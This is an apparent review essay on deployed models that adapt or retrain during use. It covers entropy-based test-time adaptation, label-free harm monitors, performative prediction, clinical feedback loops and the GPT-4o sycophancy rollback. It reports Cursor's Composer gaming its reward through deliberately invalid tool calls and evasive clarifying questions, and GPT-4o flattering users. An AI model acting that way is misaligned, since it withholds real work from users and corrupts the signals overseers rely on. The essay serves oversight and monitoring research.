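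After each batch of images, TENT adjusts the model to lower the average entropy of its predictions, and the change takes effect from the next batch. It adjusts only the normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the network's internal signals and contain less than 1% of its parameters. The entropy formula does not include the correct answer, so if the model's preferred class is wrong, the entropy falls by the same amount and the model becomes more certain of a mistake.

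Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions were more often right, and because heavier image corruption raised the entropy. On ImageNet-C, a standard test with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog, TENT reduced the error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% when only the normalisation statistics were updated. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was applied to house numbers in photographs, TENT raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

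### Confidence as both target and warning sign

If corrupted inputs raise the entropy of a model's predictions, an overseer without labels could use high entropy as a warning. TENT makes this warning less reliable because it lowers entropy whether or not the predictions improve.

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) measured the effect on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the model had nothing to adapt to. TENT lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, only slightly, from 79.95% to 79.63%. But adapting made the model overconfident, and its calibration error, the typical gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose from 0.024 to 0.089.

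On severely corrupted images, TENT's effect depended on the network. It raised the accuracy of a vision transformer from 51.7% to 62.2%, but lowered that of ResNet50 from 31.4% to 25.5%. On foggy images, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 34.0% to 1.9%. Bar and colleagues updated the models after every single image, whereas TENT was designed for larger batches, so these figures may overstate the danger in a well-configured system. Still, TENT trains both networks to be more confident, so an overseer who sees confidence rise cannot tell from that whether accuracy rose or fell.

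### Collapse

A classifier that labels every image "dog" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, which is the best possible score under TENT's objective. Researchers call it collapse when a model ends up assigning all inputs to one class or a few classes.

Collapse can develop because each update reinforces the model's current guesses, including the wrong ones. The same feedback can occur in pseudo-labelling, which trains a model on its own predictions as if they were correct labels and is also covered in the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). Wang and colleagues recognised that optimising a single prediction has a trivial solution, and tried to prevent it by optimising many predictions together with shared parameters. This makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out. In a simple two-class example, Bar and colleagues started with the best possible classifier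 and unchanged data, but minimising entropy still moved the boundary between the classes until the classifier always gave the same answer.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) proposes looking for collapse in the predictions of a whole batch. The method averages the model's raw scores over the batch, converts the average into probabilities and measures how concentrated these are. A healthy model can be confident about each image and still spread its answers over many classes, so this measure separates confidence from collapse better than the entropy of individual predictions. Its reported correlation with accuracy was 0.88 on a difficult long-running test.

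When the concentration exceeds its moving average, the method resets the layers nearest the output to their original values. The larger the excess, the more layers it resets. This keeps more of what the model has learned than an earlier method that resets the whole model at fixed intervals. Each reset also removes evidence of the damage, so an overseer needs a log of the resets to notice that the model keeps failing.

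If a model labels nearly every image from a traffic camera "car", it may have collapsed, or the camera may be recording almost nothing but cars. Overseers can distinguish the two cases by testing the model on labelled images from before deployment, because a collapsed model would label those "car" too, whatever they show.

### A test for harm without labels

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use such a labelled set to build an alarm for models that adapt without labels. Their test starts from the hypothesis that adaptation is keeping performance acceptable. At each step, the current version of the model has some true error rate on the current data. The running error is the average of these rates since deployment. The hypothesis is that, at every step:

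running error ≤ original model's error on its original data + tolerance

In most of the experiments, the tolerance was 5 percentage points.

The alarm needs evidence that the running error has passed this limit. An ordinary confidence interval is reliable for a single check, but a monitor checks after every batch, so it has many chances to be wrong. Schirmer and colleagues use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. The alarm sounds when the lower bound on the running error exceeds the upper bound on the original error plus the tolerance. They cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 20%. Podkopaev and Ramdas had earlier built this kind of alarm for a fixed model with labels.

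To replace the labels, Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of its top class. The monitor flags a prediction as uncertain if this value exceeds a threshold. The error rate can then be written as:

share wrong = share uncertain − share uncertain but right + share confident but wrong

Without labels, the monitor can observe only the share that is uncertain. It estimates the share that is uncertain but right from the original labelled data, and leaves out the confident mistakes. This gives a lower limit:

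share wrong ≥ share uncertain now − share uncertain but right on the original data

For example, suppose the original model was wrong on 20% of its original data, and uncertain but right on another 10%. If the adapted model is now uncertain about 45% of new images, at least 35% of its answers should be wrong. That is well above the limit of 25%, so the alarm sounds once there are enough data to narrow the statistical margins.

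The lower limit depends on the assumption that the share of answers that are uncertain but right rises above its original level, on average, by no more than the share that are confident but wrong. Confident mistakes therefore don't cause false alarms, but they can delay or prevent a real alarm. If the uncertain-but-right share stays at 10% in the example and another 15% of answers are confident but wrong, the true error rate is 50%, while the calculated limit is still 35%.

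TENT makes this problem worse by lowering uncertainty over time, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer mistakes. After each update, the monitor therefore runs the new model on 1,000 labelled images from the original data and chooses a new threshold. It picks the one with the highest F1 score, which rewards flagging wrong answers and penalises both missed mistakes and flagged correct answers:

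F1 = 2 × flagged mistakes / (2 × flagged mistakes + missed mistakes + flagged correct answers)

The threshold changes with the model, but the labelled images remain a fixed reference. Using only 100 of them worked almost as well, with a slight delay when the shift was gradual. The monitor has to run the model on these images after every update, which adds computation.

### How well the alarm worked

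Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with TENT and three other adaptation methods. Under severe image noise, it sounded in fewer than 25 steps with every method. It also detected excessive errors in a model that classified yearbook portraits taken after its training period.

The alarm did not go off on ordinary ImageNet photographs, or on satellite images from later years, where the error rate rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance.

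When the noise increased gradually, the running error still passed the limit with TENT, but later than without it. An alarm with access to the labels sounded first, and the label-free alarm followed fairly closely. A naive alarm that used the uncertainty values in place of the missing errors missed the problem in three of four cases, which covered an adapted and an unadapted model under two measures of error. In the wider tests, it also missed the yearbook errors with every method and raised a false alarm on ordinary photographs with one method.

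To cause a collapse, the researchers ran TENT with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy images. The model soon assigned every image to the same class, and the alarm sounded shortly afterwards, even though it relied on the collapsed model's uncertainty. The recalibration probably explains this. A collapsed model gets almost all of the labelled images wrong, so the threshold with the highest F1 score is one that flags nearly everything, and the monitor then flags nearly all new images too.

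### What the alarm leaves out

The alarm is designed to stay silent when adaptation handles a shift well, but an overseer may still want to know about the shift, as in the earlier fraud example. Suppose a hospital scanner slowly deteriorates while adaptation keeps the classifier accurate for months. An early warning would let the hospital repair the scanner before it deteriorates beyond what adaptation can correct.

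An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. If a group makes up 5% of patients and its error rate rises from 20% to 80%, the overall error rate rises by only 3 points, which is within the tolerance. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (2026) instead presents a method for choosing case by case whether to keep the adaptation, for models that mark regions in medical images. The method needs no labels because it relies on how fragmented the predicted regions are.

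The running error also responds slowly after a long healthy period. Suppose a model has an error rate of 20% for 1,000 steps, then jumps to 40%. Even if the overseer has every label, the running error takes more than 333 further steps to pass 25%. After 10,000 healthy steps, it takes more than 3,333. The alarms within 25 steps came from data that were severely noisy from the start, so they don't show how fast the alarm would react late in a deployment. Restarting the average regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

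An overseer can check the key assumption only with labels from deployment, which the method is meant to do without. In the experiments, where labels were available, the assumption held in nearly all cases for adapted models, apart from slight violations early on. This is encouraging but does not guarantee that the assumption will hold for a new kind of shift.

Whether the alarm works also depends on how it measures uncertainty. Some methods adapt only a network's last layer, which compares each image with a stored prototype for every class. With two such methods, the top-class probabilities initially varied too little to separate right answers from wrong ones, and an alarm based on them failed under severe shift. Measuring the distance to the nearest prototype worked better. Engineers therefore have to match the monitor to the adaptation method, and a monitor that worked before a software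 update may not work after it.

A few true labels can help a monitor detect rising error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines some true labels with model-generated labels. In a test with gradually increasing image noise, the true error passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor using only the true labels raised one at about step 800, and a monitor without true labels raised none during the test.

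### A test for changes in confidence

Bar and colleagues had earlier built a monitor that looks for shift instead of harm. It uses the same betting approach as the conformal tests in the previous section, but bets on whether the model's entropies have changed. Before deployment, the monitor records the entropies of the original model on ordinary, unlabelled data. For each new input, it calculates u, the share of those recorded entropies that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, u averages 0.5. The monitor's imaginary money, M, then follows the rule:

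new M = old M × [1 + ε × (u − 0.5)]

The monitor learns the size and direction of the bet, ε, from past results. As in the earlier tests, M is very unlikely ever to reach 100 unless something has changed.

The method uses the same evidence to control adaptation. It tries to restore the original distribution of entropy rather than minimize entropy. On ordinary photographs, it left ResNet50's calibration error at 0.024. On severely corrupted images, the vision transformer reached 67.4% accuracy with this method and 62.2% with TENT.

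But adaptation also makes the shift harder to detect. When Bar and colleagues slightly changed the brightness of the images, M reached about 10²⁰⁰ without adaptation but levelled off far lower with it. The images were still altered, but the model's entropies had become statistically similar to the original ones. An overseer who started a new test after the model had adapted would probably miss the shift, unless they had logged the early rise in M. Bar and colleagues waited for 100 images before allowing updates, which gave the monitor time to collect evidence.

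Schirmer and colleagues object that a change in entropy may not reduce performance. The two tests measure different things, as the table shows.

| Situation | Harm test of Schirmer and colleagues | Entropy test of Bar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation handles a shift well | silent by design | evidence grows at first, then levels off |
| A shift causes many uncertain mistakes | alarm | alarm |
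| A harmless change alters the entropies | silent if the key assumption holds | alarm |
| Mistakes increase but confidence looks normal | probably silent | silent |

An overseer could run both tests, investigating after an entropy alarm and taking the model offline after a harm alarm. Neither test covers the last case well, because both depend on the model's confidence.

### A change in class frequencies

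Some shifts leave a model's confidence unchanged but are easy to see in another signal. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news story. Its test streams contained 200 familiar items followed by 200 in which some classes had become much more common than others. Alarms based on confidence or on the model's internal representation of the text detected this change in 0% to 1% of streams. Each item still looked familiar, and the model was as confident as before.

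Counting the predicted classes worked far better. A chi-squared test compares the counts in a window of 50 predictions with the counts expected from earlier data:

χ² = sum over classes of (observed − expected)² / expected

If four topics were equally common before, the expected count for each in 50 items is 12.5. Counts of 35, 5, 5 and 5 give a chi-squared value of 54, far above the usual 5% limit of 7.8. In the experiments, this test detected the change in 95% of streams with a smaller model and 99% with a larger one, after about 36 items. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, respectively, somewhat above the 5% target.

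It is less clear whether the change did any harm. Saeed and colleagues conclude that it did not reduce accuracy, but they compare accuracy on news stories with average accuracy over four tasks, some of which are harder. With the strongest imbalance, the fine-tuned larger model was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 91.4% on the familiar mix.

Bar and colleagues expected a change in class frequencies to trigger their entropy monitor, which seems to contradict this result, but both can be true. Changing the mix of classes changes the average entropy only if the model is usually less sure about some classes than others.

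Different measures of confidence can disagree. When Saeed and colleagues introduced requests that none of the usual options covered, an alarm based on the top-class probability detected the change in 98% of streams with the smaller model, whereas one based on entropy detected it in none. The models did not adapt during these streams, so the missed shifts reflect limits of the signals. If a model also adapted in a way that raised its confidence, such alarms could miss more shifts.

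### When the monitor and the model share their evidence

The most direct recent measurement of this hiding comes from forecasting, where correct values arrive after a delay. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) added an adaptive correction to three frozen forecasting models and used the same forecast errors to update the correction and to monitor it. When they introduced a lasting change in the data, the correction compensated for it within 96 steps, the length of one forecast, while the frozen models' errors stayed at 14 to 17 times their normal level. A detector applied to the frozen models' errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, but it raised none when applied to the errors of the adapted forecasts.

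Forecasts that share target values can also cause false alarms. At every step, each model forecasts the next 96 values, so two successive forecasts have 95 target values in common. One unusual value therefore affects 96 error scores in a row, and a betting test treats each score as separate evidence. In a simulation with no change to detect, a test that should raise a false alarm in at most 3 of 60 runs on average did so in 58 or 59, compared with 2 or 3 when the target values were independent. Scoring only every 96th forecast solved the problem when the scoring model had the correct parameters, but it leaves the test with far less evidence.

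The response to an alarm can do more damage than the shift itself. In one weather data set, the automatic reset after an alarm made the forecasts diverge with two of the three models when correct values arrived immediately. This was much rarer when the values arrived late.

Label-free image classifiers have no overlapping target values, so this cause of false alarms does not directly apply to Bar and colleagues' monitor. Successive video frames could cause a similar problem, though, because they are nearly identical and do not provide independent evidence.

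Han and colleagues also found that, when the correct values arrived with realistic delays, the adapted forecasts were less accurate than the frozen ones in 29 of 30 comparisons. In those cases, the frozen model would also have given overseers a clearer warning. Another published adaptation method improved on the frozen models in all 12 comparisons outside the weather data, so the result does not apply to adaptation in general.

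## Learning from feedback that the system itself shapes

The models in the previous two sections had little effect on the data they adapted to, but other models change the data they later learn from. Suppose a bank's model rates some loan applicants as risky, so the bank charges them a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make them more likely to default. If the bank retrains the model on these results, the next version will predict the higher default rate correctly. The error disappears, but partly because the bank's response to the earlier predictions made more applicants default.

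The bank example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Engineers who overlook this influence see only a distribution shift and usually respond by retraining.

### How retraining removes the error

Suppose a model forecasts the weekly sales of a product, and shops display the product more prominently when the forecast is high. Without a forecast, sales average 10. A forecast of p adds half its own value:

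average sales = 10 + 0.5 × p

The first model is trained on sales from before deployment, so it predicts 10. Sales then rise to 15, so the forecast is 5 too low. The second model is trained on these sales and predicts 15, which raises sales to 17.5. Later versions predict 17.5, 18.75 and 19.4. The error halves with each retraining and disappears at a prediction of 20, where sales also average 20.

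Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other parameters would have a lower average loss, or penalty for errors, on the data that arise when the model is in use. Retraining a stable model on those data returns the same model.

At the stable point, the average error is zero and the model's forecasts cause half of the sales. Shops not influenced by the forecasts would still average 10 sales.

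This can hide a fault. Suppose customers lose interest, so sales without a forecast fall from 10 to 8, and shops come to rely more on the forecast, so its effect rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The retrained forecast still settles at 8/(1 − 0.6) = 20. Sales, forecasts and errors look the same as before, although demand has fallen by a fifth. The data determine only the ratio of the baseline to 1 minus the effect, just as data from the self-tuning controller's steady operation determined only the ratio b/c.

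Changing the forecast for some shops would distinguish the two cases. If the forecast were 16, sales would be 18 in the first case and 17.6 in the second. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention testing to detect whether a model's predictions affect outcomes.

Retraining doesn't always settle. In the sales example, each retraining multiplies the error by the strength of the effect, so the error shrinks only if the effect is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general condition:

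ε × β/γ < 1

ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change, β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. With squared error in the sales example, β equals γ, so the condition is again that the effect is below 1.

They also give an example in which an event always happens if its predicted probability is below one half, and never happens otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever, and every prediction is completely wrong. An overseer would notice this quickly. When predictions influence outcomes more weakly, the problem is harder to notice because retraining can remove the error.

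### Stable models that perform badly

A stable model is not necessarily the best one. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the prediction changes the chance of an event. With one choice of settings, the event has a 70% chance if the model predicts 50%, and that chance rises by 2 points for every 10 points added to the prediction. The stable prediction is 75%, because the event then happens 75% of the time.

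The average squared error is lowest when the model predicts about 83%, even though the event then happens only 77% of the time. The exaggerated prediction is less accurate as a probability, but it lowers the overall error by making the outcome less random. A developer who minimises error over the whole feedback loop may therefore reward a model for influencing people.

A stable model can even be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable models converge to the highest possible loss. For example, a website might give a topic a share θ of its front page. Readers' interest in the topic is 0.8 × θ, because people read what they see. The benefit is interest times θ, and the cost is θ²/2. At a share of 1, interest is 0.8. The retrained model treats this interest as fixed and chooses a share of 0.8. Interest then falls to 0.64,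 the next model chooses 0.64, and the share keeps shrinking toward zero. Each model is the best choice for the data it learned from, yet the net benefit falls from 0.3 toward zero, its lowest possible value.

A more sophisticated check of the errors might not help. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true results. Agreement between predictions and outcomes is therefore weak evidence that the predictions are useful.

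### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In hospitals, doctors often act on a good prediction and prevent the outcome it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays normal. In the records, the successful warning looks like a false alarm. A new model trained on those records would learn that the warning signs are fairly harmless.

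Suppose that 40% of patients with certain signs deteriorate if doctors receive no warning, and that doctors do more for patients with higher predicted risks:

share who deteriorate = 40 − 0.5 × predicted risk

Suppose a model predicts that 40% of patients will deteriorate, doctors act on the prediction, and only 20% deteriorate. The model now appears to overestimate the risk by 20 points, so engineers retrain it to predict 20%. Doctors then do less, and 30% deteriorate. After further rounds of retraining, the prediction and the outcome both settle at 26.7%. The final model is accurate on average, but a third more patients deteriorate than under the original one.

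Even without retraining, the records can make a good model look bad. For example, a model might flag 100 of 1,000 patients. Without the alerts, 60 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate. Doctors act on the alerts and prevent 40 of the 60 cases, so the records show only 20 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorating.

| Measure | Without any response to alerts | In the hospital's records |
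|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Deteriorating patients whom the model flagged | 60 of 80 | 20 of 40 |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 880 of 900 | 880 of 900 |

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a model whose true performance never changed. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, positive predictive value appeared about 65% too low and sensitivity about 40% too low. Negative predictive value stays correct if the model influences doctors only through alerts.

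They correct the other measures by estimating how many cases the extra treatment prevented. In the example, if the alerts led to 50 extra treatments and treatment prevents deterioration in 80% of such patients, the correction adds back the missing 40 cases. But if treatment works in only 60% of them, it prevented 30 cases, so the correction overstates the model's performance and an overseer could miss a real decline. The estimate of the treatment's effect also relies on the untestable assumption that no unmeasured difference between treated and untreated patients affects the outcome.

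Hospitals can also deny patients treatment because of a model's predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients whose chance of survival a model puts at 10% or more. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant. Such patients don't receive ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital would have no data showing it. This resembles incomplete learning, in which a wrong estimate prevents the action that would correct it.

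*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines when using a prediction model can harm patients even though the model still performs well after deployment. It also finds that if a model becomes worse at ranking patients by risk, this may be a sign that using it has helped them. Hospitals therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy alone whether it helps or harms patients.

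### Simulated hospitals and real ones

The best-known estimates of the damage come from simulations by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*. They used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They simulated doctors who followed predictive models' recommendations to different degrees, with treatments of varying effectiveness. They set the models to catch 90% of the patients who had the outcome, then measured specificity, the share of the other patients that the models did not flag.

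The specificity of a model that predicted death fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. When a mortality model was built after the hospital had started using a kidney injury model, its specificity fell by 8% to 15%, because the kidney injury model had already changed the records. When both models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A team that monitors only its own model could easily miss this interaction.

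Vaid and colleagues concluded that no single way of updating models works in every situation, and that hospitals may need to record when staff use a model. The ranges are wide partly because people know little in advance about how closely doctors will follow the model and how well their treatments will work. The study covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data.

Mistakes in the labels can add a second feedback loop. If a doctor accepts a model's false alarm and enters the diagnosis in the record, the next version learns to treat the alarm as correct. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) found in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that repeated updates can eventually make a model predict its own outputs instead of patients' true conditions. The learning techniques they tried could not handle this systematic corruption of the labels.

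Scotland's national health service faced the first loop when it developed a new version of SPARRA, a score for a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in the next year. Version 3 had been in use since about 2012, and family doctors could see its scores and act on them. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built version 4 from records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. If version 3 had prompted doctors to protect people with a certain risk factor, those people would have had fewer admissions, and version 4 could score the factor as harmless.

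Version 4 predicted admissions better than version 3 on data held back from training. But those data came from the same years, when doctors were already using version 3, so they weren't independent evidence and the test couldn't reveal this problem. If version 3 had helped keep a patient out of hospital, the test would favour a lower score for that patient.

Liley and colleagues could not measure how large the effect was, because no comparable data existed without the score. They proposed giving doctors the higher of the two scores. This avoids underestimating risk in this way but makes predictions slightly less accurate. It also keeps version 3's high scores for people whose risk has fallen for other reasons, such as a better treatment.

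*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) examines CHARTwatch, an early warning system for patient deterioration. Retraining on outcomes that the system had altered introduced an estimated bias that was limited at any one retraining. It changed AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, by less than 2%. But the bias added up over time, so a hospital that compared each version only with the previous one could miss it. Removing outcomes that the system may have altered could reduce the bias.

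The AUC figure is not directly comparable with the specificity losses in the simulations, and CHARTwatch is only one system. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) describes four clinical systems that became less well calibrated after deployment even though nobody retrained them or changed their settings. The decline was more closely associated with changes in how staff collected and entered data than with changes in the patients. A hospital therefore can't assume that a fall in its model's accuracy is due to the model's own influence.

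### The GPT-4o update

User ratings can create a similar loop. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a faulty update that added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

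Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions on live traffic, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. These tests use thumbs ratings, direct comparisons between answers and usage patterns, so they relied partly on the same kind of signal as the new reward. Flattery can improve the ratings used in both the tests and the reward, regardless of the quality of the advice.

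Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not explicitly asked the testers to look for it. It chose to follow favourable measurements over the testers' subjective warning, which it later called the wrong decision.

Staff monitoring early use and user feedback saw the problem clearly within two days of the full release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

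### Coding models trained on their users

Cursor's training loop, which takes hours instead of months, leaves much less time for this kind of human judgement. Jackson and colleagues explain the reward for its Tab model with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

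0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore benefits the model only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main gain was fewer unwanted interruptions, which was one of Cursor's aims. But because acceptance was also the training signal, the higher rate isn't independent evidence that the accepted code was better.

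Cursor found that training on live use had taught Composer, its larger coding model, two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. One involved the tool calls Composer makes to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

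The second failure was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits to users' code, so the model could avoid the risk of a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the model began to use them to put off risky edits. Without a correction, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

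An invented example shows how reward can rise even as users get less work done. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1 and a question earns zero. Out of 100 tasks, the model has a 90% chance of success on 70 and a 40% chance on the other 30. If it edits the code every time, it completes 75 tasks on average and earns 50 points. If it instead asks a question on each of the 30 harder tasks, it completes only 63 but earns 56 points, and the share of good edits rises from 75% to 90%. Because both the reward and the apparent quality of the edits improve, overseers would see the problem only in the falling number of edits or completed tasks.

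### When feedback exposes a fault

Live feedback can also reveal faults that pre-release tests miss. Jackson and colleagues argue that developers can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than the programmer using it, so a model trained only in simulation may fail with real people. A model that exploits a scoring flaw in simulation gets a higher score, but people who need working code are likely to object. Jackson and colleagues therefore regard each attempt to exploit the reward as, in effect, a bug report.

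OpenAI's experience partly supports this. Its offline tests had missed the sycophancy, and real use exposed it within days. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its evaluations do not cover.

A bug report helps only if it reaches someone before training has distorted it. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. An overseer can't use the reward itself to check whether it does. Suppose an update makes a model's advice 1 point worse but 3 points more pleasing, and users' ratings reflect the sum. The ratings rise by 2, both in training and in an A/B test that uses them. A separate measure of advice quality would fall by 1.

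It therefore matters most whether the signal used to judge the system is independent of the one used to train it. The expert testers' impressions of GPT-4o, which were more independent than the thumbs ratings, pointed to the problem. Composer's editing rate revealed a change that the reward had encouraged. By contrast, version 4 of the Scottish score was trained on outcomes that version 3 had altered, and its test data had the same bias.

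Independence also depends on what users can see and when they respond. A programmer often quickly learns that code doesn't run, but someone who receives flattering advice may give it a thumbs-up and discover the harm weeks later. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Slower feedback may be better evidence, but a fault would affect more users before the feedback arrived.

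An independent signal helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the update, but the company released it anyway. A signal also stops being independent if developers add it to the reward. Training on a sycophancy test or the editing rate will improve that measure directly, so developers will need a different one to check whether the underlying behaviour has improved.

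## Language models and agents that change in use

An update can also change behaviour that users' feedback rarely covers. Most conversations with a language model are about code, emails, homework and similar tasks, and few include a dangerous request that the model should refuse, pressure to say something false, or an instruction to accept correction or shut down. If a company keeps training its model on ordinary use, the data will contain little about how the model should behave in those cases.

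In control theory, an input lacks persistent excitation when it varies too little to determine every parameter. By analogy, updates driven by ordinary use may leave refusals, honesty under pressure and acceptance of correction largely unconstrained. These behaviours could then shift while every signal from ordinary use looks healthy. This is an inference from control theory rather than an established result about language models.

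### A counterpart to excitation

Suppose a model has only two adjustable numbers, a and b. Its style on ordinary requests depends on a + b, and its tendency to refuse dangerous requests depends on a alone. Training starts at a = 3 and b = 1, and users' feedback indicates that a + b should be 2. The usual training method changes each number in proportion to its effect on the error, so both fall by 1, to a = 2 and b = 0. The training error is now zero, but the tendency to refuse has fallen by a third. More training on the same feedback won't restore it, because every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 fits equally well.

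A few examples of refusals would supply the missing equation. If they require a to be 3, the only solution is a = 3 and b = −1, which also gives the right style. Continual learning has a similar technique called rehearsal, which mixes stored or generated examples from earlier training into the new data. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rate it the most direct remedy for catastrophic forgetting, a sharp fall in performance on old tasks after training on new ones. Its drawbacks are the storage it needs and, where the old examples contain personal data, the risk to privacy.

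Such examples are too rare in ordinary use to replace rehearsal. If one conversation in 10,000 tested refusals, an update based on 1,000 conversations would have a 90% chance of containing none. The feedback would also have to reward the right behavior. A user who wanted dangerous instructions will probably rate a refusal badly, and the GPT-4o update showed that ratings can reward agreement over good advice. Engineers who add a test signal to a boiler don't face this problem, because the boiler's actual response is by definition the correct one to learn from.

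### Where the comparison fails

Excitation matters in control because a process has true parameters for the estimator to find. A large network has no single true set of weights, since swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. For a network, it therefore makes more sense to ask whether the data determine what the model does in rare situations than whether they identify the weights.

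The formal results do not apply to language models either. The rule of one sine wave for every two parameters is for a different kind of system, and a model with 8 billion weights would need about 4 billion frequencies to satisfy it. The stability limit for Åström's controller came from equations for a loop with one output and one estimate, and no comparable equation predicts when a language model will stop refusing harmful requests.

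When a model becomes slightly worse at refusing requests, most users will never make the request that would expose the change. The model also doesn't oscillate like a badly tuned controller, so bursts are unlikely to reveal the problem to overseers. The problem is closer to incomplete learning, in which a wrong estimate can last indefinitely.

Training a network on one kind of task can also improve its behaviour on another, so missing data do not imply harm. Experiments are needed to show whether the untested behaviours change.

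### What changed when models learned maths and programming

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a model's safety training. Elcock, Shen and colleagues studied a much wider range of behaviour in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026). They took four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that already followed instructions and refused harmful requests, and trained each one further on maths problems or programming tasks. They then measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, sycophancy, bias, power-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). Neither data set was about these behaviours, so the experiment is a reasonable test of the inference from excitation.

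They compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it writes its own solutions and a program rewards the correct ones. The table covers all 60 combinations of model and behaviour, with results averaged over the two kinds of task.

| Result | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
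|---|---|---|
| Average size of change, in percentage points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Combinations that clearly changed | 18 | 3 |
| Combinations equivalent to the original, within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Combinations with an unclear result | 10 | 10 |

Supervised fine-tuning had its largest effects on safety, factuality and controllability (which includes corrigibility and power-seeking). Individual changes ranged from −26 to +18 points, and harmful and beneficial changes were about equally common. All three clear changes under reinforcement learning occurred in the largest model. It became more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it made up answers much more often.

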